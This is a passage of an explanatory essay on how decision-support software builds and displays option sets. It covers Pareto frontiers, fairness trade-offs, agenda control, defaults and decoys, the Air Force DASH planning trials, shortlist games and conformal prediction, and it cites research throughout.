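| B | 47 | 12 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 36.5 | 32.6 |
| C | 43 | 8 | 41.4 | 38.2 | 36.0 | 33.4 |
| D | 40 | 4 | 39.2 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 35.2 |
| E | 45 | 14 | 42.2 | 36.6 | 32.75 | 28.2 |

B dominates E because it saves two more lives and has a smaller gap. Among the remaining options, A ranks first when w is below 0.375, B when w is between 0.375 and 0.875, and D when w is above 0.875.

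C does not have the best score at any weight. It is Pareto-optimal, since every policy that saves more lives has a larger gap, but its score comes closest when w is 0.875, where it is still half a point behind B and D. A tool that builds its option set by varying the weight will therefore never show C. An authority that wanted to save more lives than D with a smaller gap than B would wrongly conclude that no such policy exists.

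The compromise in the drug example could tie for first place because the frontier there was a straight line. Here, a straight line from B to D passes through 43.5 lives at a gap of 8 points, and C lies just below it, so no weights can select C. Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, calls such Pareto-optimal options "unsupported". *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) sets out the general result that positive weights always lead to a Pareto-optimal option, but are certain to reach every such option only if the frontier has no dents like the one at C.

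A weight also cannot express a hard limit, such as the drug planner's 10-point cap. According to *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026), weighted sums are "fully compensatory", which means a large enough gain on one objective can make up for a loss on another.

Hayes and colleagues point out that randomising can fill in the dents. If the authority tossed a coin between B and D, it could expect to save 43.5 lives with an average gap of 8 points. On average, this is better than C, but the authority will build only one set of clinics, and the gap will be either 12 points or 4. Averages make more sense for a policy applied many times. Even then, Hayes and colleagues expect that patients would object to a system that chose their medicines at random.

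A better remedy is to maximise one objective while capping the others. If the software maximises lives saved, any cap on the gap from 8 points up to just under 12 leads to C. The seemingly technical choice between weights and caps can therefore determine whether a compromise appears on the screen. Some working systems don't offer caps. The dispatch software at Just Eat Takeaway, the food-delivery company where Ceyhan works, matches orders to couriers using either weights or a strict order of priority.

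For large problems, software may also have to use approximate solutions. Laufer and colleagues warn that without a guarantee of how close an approximation is to the best solution, people may unknowingly accept one that is far from it. In one of Ceyhan's tests, the dispatch software returned a solution that was no better than an earlier one on any objective and had six more minutes of pickup delay. Deciding when to stop searching means deciding how much a better option would be worth, although few people would think of it as an ethical choice.

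### Adding objectives and shortening the list

Suppose the health authority also cares about patients' average travel time, which is 20 minutes under policy E and 40 under the others. No other policy then dominates E, because none matches it on travel time. With a weight of 0.5 on the gap, E scores highest if a 20-minute saving counts for more than three lives. The software discarded E before because nobody had listed travel time as an objective.

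Designers can protect against such omissions by listing more objectives, but the software can then rule out fewer options. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) reports that, in artificial problems with random sets of ten solutions, about 30% were undominated with two objectives, 50% with three, over 70% with four and over 90% with six. Hayes and colleagues mention a military tank purchase analysed using some seventeen objectives. With that many, discarding dominated options may hardly shorten the list, so most of the selection depends on whatever rule the designers use next.

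Whoever shortens the lists will need some rule, because the lists can be very long. Ceyhan's test problems with three objectives averaged 4,928 Pareto-optimal options each. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) calls the task of choosing a fixed number of these options Pareto pruning, and approaches it through social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions. The aim is a short list that represents the trade-offs in the full set.

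One popular idea is to look for knees, which *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (2025) describes as options where a small improvement on any objective would mean a large loss on at least one other. In the clinic example, B comes closest. Moving from A to B loses about 0.4 lives for each point the gap narrows, while moving from B to C loses a whole life per point. The lung committee chose its 10% weight at a similar bend. A bend is a sensible place to look, but it shows only where the trade-off changes. An authority willing to give up two lives for each point should choose D, which a shortlist of knees might not include.

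Designers could also spread the options evenly along the frontier or keep those an AI ranks highest. According to *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (2023), there is no standard procedure for exploring a computed set, and support for ethical questions such as distributive justice is only beginning to emerge. Even keeping a dominated option could do harm, because showing E could make B look more attractive.

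### The frontier between fairness and performance

Many studies of these frontiers concern systems that predict something about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan, and then make a yes-or-no decision. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove that every Pareto-optimal rule for such systems applies a threshold to the predicted probability, and that the threshold can differ between groups. They measure performance by the decision maker's average benefit, and fairness by comparing the average benefit the decisions bring each group. The frontier is in the same place whether engineers pursue fairness by adjusting the data, the training or the final decisions.

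The proof works by swapping people within a group. In the simplest case, a bank approves some applicants who are unlikely to repay and rejects others in the same group who are more likely to. The bank could reject a few of the less likely applicants and approve a few of the more likely ones, raising its profit while keeping the group's average benefit the same. A rule that allows such a swap can't be Pareto-optimal, and every rule except a threshold rule allows one.

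Auditors can use the frontier as a benchmark. They need only the distribution of probabilities within each group to locate it, and they can then measure how far an existing system falls short. Discrimination lawsuits can similarly depend on whether the decision maker could have reached its goal with less inequality.

Wilms and Heitz tested the approach on US census data by predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. They compared their thresholds with an existing training method that had no access to the protected characteristic. Their thresholds produced a better frontier, but the other method had also learned to apply different cut-offs to the two groups, which is possible when other features reveal a person's group. A company that removes the protected characteristic from its data may therefore still end up with group-specific rules if it seeks the best trade-offs. Some people regard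 such rules as discriminatory, and Wilms and Heitz ask whether the same judgement should apply when the rules arise indirectly.

Wilms and Heitz also use two simulated groups to show how the frontier depends on the fairness measure. The decision maker gains one unit from each correct positive decision and loses half a unit from each wrong one. If the decision maker ignores fairness, the best rule accepts everyone for whom a positive decision has at least a one-third probability of being correct. When Wilms and Heitz measured fairness by comparing the share of each group accepted, every rule on the frontier accepted the people above some probability cut-off.

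They then tried a measure suited to a treatment with severe side effects. A patient with the disease gains one unit from treatment, and a patient without it loses one. On most of the resulting frontier, the system reversed the rule for one group and treated that group's patients who were least likely to have the disease.

This happens because, just before the reversal, the thresholds are set so that the system treats everyone in the better-off group, including people whom the treatment will probably harm. The decision maker can then narrow the gap further with the least loss by withholding treatment from the members of that group who are most likely to need it. Philosophers call this levelling down, because it achieves equality by making some people worse off. A hospital could hardly defend such a rule, but it is Pareto-optimal, and it lets the decision maker reach exact equality with a much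 smaller loss than ordinary thresholds do. Software that discards dominated options would keep this rule and remove the ordinary thresholds.

The theorem covers only one fairness measure at a time, so it doesn't directly apply to a lender who considers both approval rates and error rates, as in Zhang and colleagues' example. Designers also generally can't satisfy every measure at once. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (Buijsman, 2023) gives the example of a bank whose male and female customers have different incomes. The bank can't lend to men and women equally often and also have them default equally often. Equal lending can even hurt the poorer group if more of its members receive loans they can't afford. Baumann similarly finds cases where a constraint intended to improve fairness makes some subgroups significantly worse off.

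### Methods that learn what a person wants

Interactive methods alternate between computing options and asking the user for a reaction, so designers don't have to compute the whole set in advance. In *Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning* (2026), the software proposes a route, the user names the objective they most want to improve, and the software looks for a Pareto-optimal route that does better on it. The designers developed this form of interaction with the intended users.

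*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents a more elaborate system, Active-MoSH. For each objective, the person sets a hard bound that no option may break and a soft bound they would like to reach. A clinician planning internal radiotherapy might aim to cover more than 95% of the tumour and refuse anything below 90%. For the bladder, the clinician might prefer a dose under 513 centigrays and insist on one under 601.

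The software shows a few plans, and the clinician changes one bound. The software treats this change as a ranking of the displayed plans, with those closest to the new bound at the top, and updates its estimate of the clinician's priorities. It then computes a larger set of plans and cuts it to a few that cover the range of priorities the clinician might have. Another component looks for plans just outside a bound that do better on a different objective. This partly solves the problem of hidden trade-offs, because the clinician can find out how much a bound worsens the results on other objectives.

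Chen and colleagues tested Active-MoSH with 21 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers chose AI-generated pictures of Albert Einstein or Barack Obama for the cover of an educational magazine, balancing realism against vivid colour. They also used three simpler methods, in which they picked the better of two images, ranked all the images or ranked some of them.

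By the second round, participants using Active-MoSH had found better images than with paired choices or full rankings, although the evidence was borderline (p ≈ 0.05). The advantage over partial rankings was not statistically significant. Participants gave Active-MoSH 4.25 out of 5 for letting them express their preferences, against 2.58 to 3.58 for the other methods. They also rated its mental effort higher, at 3.75 against 2.25 to 3.00. They reported trusting it more, but their behaviour didn't clearly confirm this. Chen and colleagues expected people who trusted the system to stop soon after finding a good image, but how soon they stopped did not differ significantly between methods.

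The instructions implied how realistic and colourful the cover should be, so the study mainly tested whether people could steer towards a target they were given. Working out what one wants is a different and probably harder task. The radiotherapy test used a real clinical case, but a computer simulated the clinician's responses.

Ceyhan's ParetoChat lets people state their wishes in ordinary language, which a language model converts into weights or priorities. In a test with 449 food orders, a user asked three times for the shortest possible delivery delay. The model gave delay 80% of the weight the first two times and 90% the third. It put delay strictly first only when the user asked for the "lexicographic method", the technical name for a strict order of priority. ParetoChat displays the weights it has used, so users who understand what they mean can correct it.

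Ceyhan also ran simulations in which another language model played the user and tried to satisfy a hidden set of preferences. With ParetoChat, the simulated user looked at five to seven options on average, compared with roughly 9 to 25 for two older methods, but the results were less consistent. On problems with three objectives and simple linear preferences, the simulated user found the best option in only 1 of 30 runs. It succeeded in 9 of 30 when Ceyhan told it to continue for at least 15 rounds, which few real managers would have the patience to do.

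More basically, people may not have fixed preferences for the software to discover. Ceyhan cites observations by Pekka Korhonen and Jyrki Wallenius that people reconsider options they had rejected and develop preferences along the way. They often stop after a few rounds, perhaps because they are satisfied or tired, and their final choice may depend on where they started. When a person leaves every bound unchanged, Active-MoSH assigns more confidence to its estimate of their priorities. That is reasonable if the person is satisfied, but it could be a mistake if they are just tired.

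These methods fix some of the earlier problems. A person can explore trade-offs without guessing at weights, and a method that searches with bounds can find compromises like policy C. The shortlist also depends on the person's own reactions rather than on a rule that the designers chose for everyone. Active-MoSH lets the operator move the hard limits too, which is an improvement only if the operator is entitled to do so. But the system learns the clinician's priorities, and the patient may have different ones. Ceyhan acknowledges that ParetoChat cannot support group decisions, does not systematically look for missing criteria, and assumes that the chosen objectives cover everything relevant.

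The health authority can discard E as dominated because B is better on both lives saved and the gap between groups, but that comparison doesn't establish whether those are the right things to measure. Buijsman writes that there are "no technical answers" to which fairness measure to use or which point on the frontier to pick. If nobody thinks of travel time, the authority won't find E by exploring the other four policies.

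## How the set on offer and its display steer the choice

A person can choose freely from a set of options and still end up with the outcome somebody else wanted. Political scientists call the power to decide which options people get "agenda control", and they studied it in referendums long before software could generate options.

Suppose a town votes on its school budget, on a scale from 0 to 100. A typical voter would like to spend 50, but if the voters reject the school board's proposal, the budget stays at 20. The board wants to spend as much as it can, so it proposes 79. The voter accepts because 79 is 29 points from 50, while 20 is 30 points away. The board determined the result without lying to the voter or applying pressure, by never offering 50, which the voter would have much preferred.

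The voter accepts a proposal only if it is closer to their ideal than the status quo, a rule that *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) also uses. Under this rule, the board's power depends on what happens if the voter rejects the proposal.

| Budget if the voter says no | Highest whole-number budget the voter will accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 |
| 20 | 79 |
| 40 | 59 |
| 45 | 54 |

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out the general version for majority votes. They assumed that the agenda setter wants the largest possible budget, knows what voters want and makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the fallback is below what the median voter wants, lowering it never reduces the budget that passes and can raise it. Their example was Oregon, where school boards needed voters' approval to spend more than an amount based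 on the district's 1916 spending. Districts that had spent little in 1916 had low fallbacks, often zero, so Romer and Rosenthal predicted that they would now spend more than similar districts with higher fallbacks.

The model probably exaggerates the setter's power. Rosenthal (2012) acknowledged in *The Setter Model* that the model imposes "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. In the experiments reported in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control* (Eavey and Miller, 1983), agenda monopolists had to bargain with the voters and couldn't simply impose their favourite outcome.

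Offering several options doesn't necessarily weaken the setter. If the school board offers 79, 85 and 90, the voter still picks 79. In the drug example, a software firm that favoured group A could show the planner four splits that each give group B fewer than 50 courses and so leave a gap of more than 38 points. If rejecting all four meant the drug went unused, the planner would have to accept one of them.

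### Proposals made one after another

Interactive tools reveal options in stages, which gives the setter more opportunities to steer the choice. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) describes a setter who can adjust each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
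| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

Policy Z is in force, and the agenda setter wants W. She proposes Y, which voters 2 and 3 prefer to Z. She then proposes X, which voters 1 and 2 prefer to Y, and finally W, which voters 1 and 3 prefer to X. The group ends up with W, although all three voters prefer Z to W.

The setter can steer even voters who look ahead. In the first vote, farsighted voters can work out that accepting Y will lead to W and rejecting it will lead to X. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they vote for Y. Ali and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the setter always gets her favourite policy if every other policy has an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. The result depends on a deadline. In earlier research they cite, the setter had much less power when the group could reopen the question indefinitely.

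A single operator with consistent preferences can't cycle back to an earlier option in this way, because they prefer each option they accept to the one before, but a committee can if its members disagree and an analyst decides which policies to compute next.

### Defaults

The display can steer people even when it includes every option they might want. The best evidence about professionals concerns defaults, which take effect unless someone changes them.

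In October 2020, researchers at the University of Michigan lowered the number of opioid doses suggested on the electronic discharge form for young tonsillectomy patients from 30 to 12, without telling the surgeons. The share of prescriptions for 12 doses rose by 45 percentage points and the number of doses fell by 29%, compared with a control group. Patients did not report worse pain control. Chua, Thorne and colleagues later interviewed 16 of the doctors for *Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* (2023). None had noticed the change. Ten had written prescriptions for 12 doses, and several of those ten thought the change hadn't affected them. One senior surgeon accepted that it had, but "not with my knowledge".

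*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) tested a default triggered by an algorithm. The trial randomly assigned 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee, with 562 eligible patients, to usual care or the new system. Each week, software searched the records for patients who might benefit from palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms and distress. In the clinics with the new system, doctors received a message that a referral would go ahead unless they opted out within 48 hours, and those who opted out were asked for a reason. The doctors opted out for about a tenth of the patients. In these clinics, 44% of patients had a consultation, compared with 8% under usual care.

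Some of that difference may be because a nurse phoned patients to offer the visit. But Courtright, Madden and colleagues (2024), in *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, found a similar pattern in a much larger trial at 11 American hospitals, which switched to default orders at different times. Among the 24,065 patients in the main analysis, the share who received a consultation rose from 16.6% to 43.9%, although hospital stays were no shorter.

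A review of hospital records systems, *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, describes a test of a default setting. Doctors ordered a platelet count after a blood transfusion for 7% of patients before it became the default, 59.4% while it was the default, and 7.5% after the researchers reversed the change. All nine default changes in the review moved doctors in the intended direction, although some of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

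Defaults have less effect when people already do what the default suggests. In *Effect of an Electronic Health Record “Nudge” on Opioid Prescribing*, a new default clearly changed prescribing only at the site where few prescriptions had followed the national guidelines.

The doctors in these studies were making routine decisions, often in a hurry. A health planner deciding which patients will live would presumably think harder, so the studies don't show that the planner would accept whichever row the software had already ticked. Still, the Michigan interviews are a reason not to rely on operators' assurances that the display hasn't influenced them.

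### Order, the middle option and long lists

The order of the rows might matter simply because a tired operator may read the first few carefully and skim the rest. Sorting by lives saved would then draw attention to different options than sorting by the gap.

People may also favour the middle option because it looks like a sensible compromise. If a designer shows the drug planner options 1, 2 and 3, the middle one is option 2, which saves 220 lives with a gap of 28 points. Showing options 2, 3 and 4 instead makes the middle one option 3, which saves 200 lives with a gap of 8 points. The best-known evidence for this effect comes from people choosing between consumer products such as cameras, so its strength among doctors or commanders is uncertain.

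Adding options doesn't necessarily weaken a default's influence. *Decision Science Can Inform Clinical Trade-Offs Regarding Cardiotoxic Cancer Treatments* cites research in which defaults influenced medical decisions more as the number of alternatives increased. If that holds for option sets, a planner shown 241 splits with one row highlighted could be easier to steer than a planner shown four.

### Anchors and decoys

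Anchoring is people's tendency to keep their judgements close to the first number they see. Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023), in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices*, looked for it in people working with an AI helper. They recruited 400 Americans online without selecting for professional expertise. Each participant turned two dials to search for the highest score among 576 hidden combinations, first alone and then with an AI controlling one of the dials. Half the participants saw the best possible score above the dials. In a separate split, half played to gain points and half to avoid losing them.

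Both the displayed score and the framing affected how people worked with the AI and how well they did. Some participants relied on the AI too much and did worse as a result, especially when they were trying to avoid losses. But people could also use the score to tell when they could stop searching, so the experiment can't show how far an irrelevant number would mislead an expert.

According to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, a decoy was originally defined as an option that one alternative dominates and another does not. Adding a decoy makes the dominating alternative more popular, even if hardly anyone picks the decoy.

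The clinic policies in the previous section included a natural decoy, policy E, which only B dominates. Showing E should draw choices towards B and away from A, C and D. A designer could favour any of these four policies by adding an option that only that policy dominates.

| Policy to promote | Lives saved / gap | Decoy to add | Lives saved / gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 / 20 | F | 49 / 22 |
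| B | 47 / 12 | E | 45 / 14 |
| C | 43 / 8 | G | 42 / 9 |
| D | 40 / 4 | H | 39 / 5 |

In each row, the decoy loses only to the policy beside it. The designer would not have to hide anything or change any estimates to steer the choice.

*Deviations of rational choice* describes a well-known experiment by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky in which people could take either $6 or a nice pen, and 36% took the pen. When another group could also choose a plain pen, only 2% chose it, but the nice pen's share rose to 46%. This was a consumer choice with very low stakes, so the size of the effect may be different in more serious decisions.

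*The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* reports that researchers have found decoy effects in many other settings, even in slime moulds. But it also notes that later work by Frederick and colleagues and by Yang and Lynn casts doubt on how robust the effect is in consumer decisions, where it first became famous. In an experiment with 38 people, described in *Attraction to similar options*, participants chose the promoted option 52% of the time, when 50% would be chance. Only seven people differed clearly from chance, and two of those chose the promoted option less often. Adding policy E therefore might not swing a health authority's decision.

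A tool that shows only Pareto-optimal options avoids this kind of decoy if its calculations are right. An approximate search can include one by accident, as the food-delivery software did in Ceyhan's test.

### Thousands of plans in an hour

The US Air Force has tested option generators with military staff in a series of trials called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second, DASH-2, the task was to match aircraft and weapons to targets. Staff using traditional methods produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

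Not all of the AI's plans would have worked. Major General Robert Claude said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. In the Air Force's own, more favourable account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as the human teams after only two weeks of development. Both accounts can be true if the human teams' plans also contained mistakes.

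Henley adds that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need nearly 17 hours to review one company's output. In practice, software would have to rank or filter the plans, and the officer would choose from whatever remained. Claude wanted a human to check that the plans were viable, but subtle errors are hard to find at ten seconds per plan.

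Some of the strangest plans could also be the most valuable. Simpson, in *AlphaGo’s Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, calls this "unpredictable brilliance". In 2016, the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that it calculated a human would play once in 10,000 times. The move baffled expert commentators, but later analysis suggested that it had won the game. A commander who sees an equally odd plan must decide whether to trust it, and remains accountable for the result. A conventional plan is easier to defend, so commanders may pass over a brilliant option even when it is in the set.

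The third trial, DASH-3, gave planners from the United States, Canada and Britain a wider range of problems, such as protecting a disabled ship or moving aircraft from a damaged base. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of those made by human planners, who took around 19 minutes.

This comparison favours the software because it sets the best of several tools against the typical human result, and the organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems under stressful conditions. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same background documents, about 20 pages in all, but the company behind the best tool had reorganised the data so that its software could use them. Breaking Defense's *Air Force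 says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports these details and adds that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

Even so, doubling the share of workable plans would be a real achievement. The trials measured whether plans would work, though, not whether commanders chose well between harms, and a viable plan can still kill far too many civilians. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said that the AI gave the team "a solid starting point to build from". That could save a lot of time, but it could also anchor the team, keeping its final plan too close to the AI's suggestion.

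### Civilian harm and military advantage

The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage, a rule lawyers call proportionality. Planning software can display an estimate of each, but critics argue that scores on a screen can't capture this weighing. The legal test is what a reasonable commander, acting in good faith, would conclude in the circumstances, and there is no set formula for weighing a child's death against the destruction of a radar station. Civilian harm also includes injuries, displacement and the loss of water or power, and the military's estimating tools have often left out secondary explosions and other knock-on effects.

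A precise figure can also change how people judge the harm. In 2011, the US military introduced limits on how many civilian deaths a commander could accept in a strike without asking a superior. It intended the limits only to send difficult decisions up the chain of command. But critics say the limits acted as anchors, so that a limit of 30 could make 20 expected deaths seem acceptable before anyone had asked how to avoid them. The Pentagon had dropped the limits from its doctrine by 2018.

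An option set could have the same effect without any formal limit. Suppose the software shows a plan that would probably kill 12 civilians beside plans that would kill 30 and 45. The first plan looks restrained by comparison, and the commander may approve it for that reason, although the other plans have no bearing on whether 12 deaths would be excessive.

Supporters can reply that explicit alternatives make people think. If the software shows a plan that would probably kill twelve civilians beside one that would probably kill three for the same military advantage, the commander has to ask what would justify the other nine deaths. Attackers have a legal duty to take feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians, and a commander can't choose a safer plan that nobody has proposed. Human staffs may not have time to propose one, and a 2023 US Army handbook says that when time is extremely short,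 a commander can have the staff develop a single course of action. If the software generated ten plans, even imperfect ones, the commander could compare that course of action with them.

This reply is a good argument for showing commanders more alternatives, but it doesn't support combining civilian harm and military advantage into one score. It also depends on the software searching for plans that spare civilians. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the DASH-3 work, listed the factors its tools considered as risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces. "Risk" could cover many things, but his list doesn't include civilian harm. If designers leave it out of the search, a commander could examine hundreds of plans and never see the one with three deaths.

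### Reducing the designer's influence

The obvious remedy for a default is "active choice", in which the software selects nothing in advance and the operator has to pick. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* describes a trial of this approach with 96 primary care doctors in 32 clinics. A third of the doctors worked as usual. The others received a list of patients eligible for statins, which lower cholesterol, and had to say whether they would prescribe them. Half of the doctors who received the list also saw how they compared with their colleagues.

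The trial was meant to increase statin prescribing, so it used active choice as another way of steering doctors. It didn't test whether their decisions came closer to what they or their patients would want on reflection. Someone had still chosen which patients to list and which drug to ask about.

Warnings may do little to counteract a default. *Effect of a Default Order vs an Alert* found that hospital doctors tested more patients for hepatitis C when the test was a default order than when they were shown a pop-up alert. A message telling the drug planner to consider all four options would probably have even less effect if the software had already ticked one. Organisations could instead switch the default for a while, as the platelet-count study did. If the operators' choices switch too, the display is partly determining what they choose.

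Another proposal is to have operators record a judgement before they see the options. The drug planner might write that the gap should be no more than 10 points. If the planner then picked option 2, with its gap of 28 points, that choice would need explaining. Most tests of this idea involve a single recommendation, where the operator's first answer and the machine's are easy to compare. With an option set, a change of mind is harder to interpret. The planner may have been swayed by the display, or may have learned that narrowing the gap from 28 points to 8 would mean 20 more deaths, which is a good reason to reconsider.

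A "none of these" button addresses agenda control more directly, but its value depends on what happens when the planner presses it. If nobody then receives the drug, the planner has no more power than the voter whose school budget would fall to zero. If a reasonable existing policy applies instead, designers have less power to make the planner accept a poor option. Romer and Rosenthal similarly argue that a decent fallback can control public agencies' budgets better than the threat of no budget.

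The button would be even more useful if the planner could also enter a different split and have the software calculate the results. Eavey and Miller's voters had some of this freedom because they could bargain. In the image-labelling experiment, people with that freedom made more mistakes. It would take the drug planner more time, and patients may be waiting while the software calculates another split.

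## Experiments in which people choose from an algorithm's shortlist

Forbidding people to choose outside an algorithm's shortlist gives its designers more power over them, but it can protect people from their mistakes. Researchers have measured this protection mostly in games and labelling tasks, where they can tell whether someone chose well.

### Narrowing the choice in a wildfire game

Straitouri and colleagues recruited 1,600 people online, who each played the wildfire game described earlier ten times. A map of 100 tiles shows healthy forest, fires and burnt ground. On each turn, the player puts out one burning tile, and the remaining fires may then spread to healthy neighbours. A fire that the player doesn't put out dies after three turns. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left.

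The AI agent had learned the task from 150,000 practice games. It gives each burning tile a value, and the software rescales these values so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The player may choose any tile that satisfies

value ≥ 1 − ε

where ε (epsilon) is a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose four tiles have values of 1, 0.94, 0.7 and 0. At ε = 0.1 the player can choose between the top two, and at ε = 0.5 among the top three. As before, a setting of 0 effectively hands the game to the AI, and a setting of 1 leaves it to the player. The software also adds a small random bonus to every tile except the best, so a tile just below the cut-off sometimes gets in.

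Straitouri and colleagues tried about 40 values of ε, with 400 games at each, and measured losses roughly by the number of tiles lost to fire. At the best setting, people choosing from the AI's shortlist had losses 29.65% lower than people playing alone and 2.31% lower than the AI, which itself did much better than people playing alone. If the AI lost 40 tiles in a typical game, people choosing from its shortlist would lose about 39.

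Even a small advantage over the AI is notable, because complementarity is hard to achieve. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that empirical studies typically fail to find it. According to *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026), people working with an AI usually do better than people alone, but often no better than the stronger of the two alone.

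The design guarantees that the best setting will do at least as well on average as either the AI or the person alone, because one end of the scale reproduces the AI's play and the other reproduces the person's. It doesn't guarantee that a setting in between will do better than both, so the 2.31% is the more informative figure. That figure is probably a little too high, because Straitouri and colleagues used the same games to find the best of 40 settings and to measure its advantage, and chance probably helped the setting that came out best. However, several settings beat the AI, and the difference was statistically significant for settings between 0.08 and 0.12 (p = 0.01).

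Fewer options may help by preventing choices that are serious mistakes by the AI's ratings. With ε near 0.1, the shortlist contains only tiles that the AI rates nearly as high as the best one. The player still decides between close alternatives, where the AI's ranking is probably least reliable and a person looking at the map may sometimes notice something it missed. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and Straitouri and colleagues say that researchers need to understand better what makes the combination work. In the game, the AI and the player had the same map. A doctor who has talked to a patient may have information that the software lacks, which could make the doctor's contribution larger than the player's.

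Players got the best results at a setting that gave them fairly little freedom to choose. A designer who cares only about outcomes would use that setting, but one who wants the decision to be the operator's own might accept worse results to offer a longer list.

The designer also has to find the best value of ε. Straitouri and colleagues prove that a small change in ε changes the average result only slightly, because the random bonus smooths out sudden jumps. Their search method relies on this. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into two halves and tries the midpoint of each in a few games. It then drops any interval whose midpoint does so badly that the best value is unlikely to lie inside, halves the remaining intervals and tries the new midpoints in more games. In simulations based on the players' results, this came closer to the best value than spreading the same number of games evenly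 over the range. A bad value in the game loses only a few imaginary trees, but a hospital that searched this way would have to treat some patients under values that turned out to be worse.

### How conformal prediction builds a set

For questions with a right answer, such as what a photograph shows, designers often use conformal prediction. This statistical method builds a set of answers that includes the right one in a chosen proportion of cases, such as 90%.

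The method starts with a classifier that gives each possible label a probability. Engineers test it on calibration examples, which have known answers and were not used in training. For each example, they subtract the probability of the right label from 1, so a higher result means the classifier did worse. With 99 examples and a 90% target, they sort the results and use the 90th smallest as the threshold.

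Suppose the threshold is 0.80. The set for a new image then includes every label with a probability of at least 20%.

| Image | Dog | Bear | Cat | Elephant | Set shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 93% | 3% | 3% | 1% | Dog |
| Blurred | 40% | 32% | 21% | 7% | Dog, bear, cat |

More generally, if there are n calibration examples and the designer tolerates an error rate of α, the threshold is the kth smallest result, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The method then guarantees that

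P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

Statisticians call this probability the coverage. The guarantee holds because a new image from the same source as the 99 examples is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 results. Its result therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest, in which case the right label is in the set.

This reasoning holds even for a poor classifier, which produces larger sets. A good classifier also produces larger sets when an image is difficult, so a set's size indicates how uncertain the prediction is. A designer who wants higher coverage must accept larger sets, which *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) compares to hedging.

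Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, warn that the coverage guarantee is easy to misread. It holds on average over many cases and gives little information about any one case. For example, if 80% of images are easy and have 95% coverage, and the rest are hard and have 70% coverage, overall coverage is 90%. Someone who trusts every set equally will be misled most often on the hard images, where they need the most help.

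A conformal set also doesn't show which of its labels are more likely. In the example, the person sees dog, bear and cat, but not that the classifier gives dog almost twice the probability of cat. People have to decide for themselves how to use the list. Hullman and colleagues describe an earlier image-labelling study in which some participants chose an answer and then checked whether it was in the set, while others looked at the set first and considered only the labels in it. Clinicians interviewed for another study described more specific uses, such as ruling out a condition that would make a treatment dangerous.

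### When the right answer is missing

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* reports the image-labelling experiment that compared strict sets with lenient ones. In it, 2,751 people gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 distorted photographs, each belonging to one of 16 categories, such as dog, chair or truck. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier 84.8%.

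The strict version let participants choose only from the set, while the lenient version added an "Other" button for the remaining labels. The researchers prepared every set the classifier could produce for each photograph at any level of coverage, so they could compare the two versions at every level.

A strict set makes a mistake certain whenever the right label is missing. Leaving aside the rare empty set, for which participants could choose any label, this means that

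accuracy = coverage × accuracy when the set contains the right label

Lowering the coverage makes the sets shorter, which tends to raise the second factor. Except on the easier photographs, people chose correctly more often when a set containing the right label was smaller. But lower coverage also reduces the first factor, so people have to choose better to keep the same overall accuracy. The formula gives the following requirements.

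| Coverage | Accuracy needed within the set to match people alone | Accuracy needed within the set to match the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 76.8% | 85.7% |
| 95% | 80.0% | 89.3% |
| 90% | 84.4% | 94.2% |
| 85% | 89.4% | 99.8% |

People choosing from the sets could do as well as the classifier only if coverage was at least 84.8%, and at 85% they would have to choose almost perfectly.

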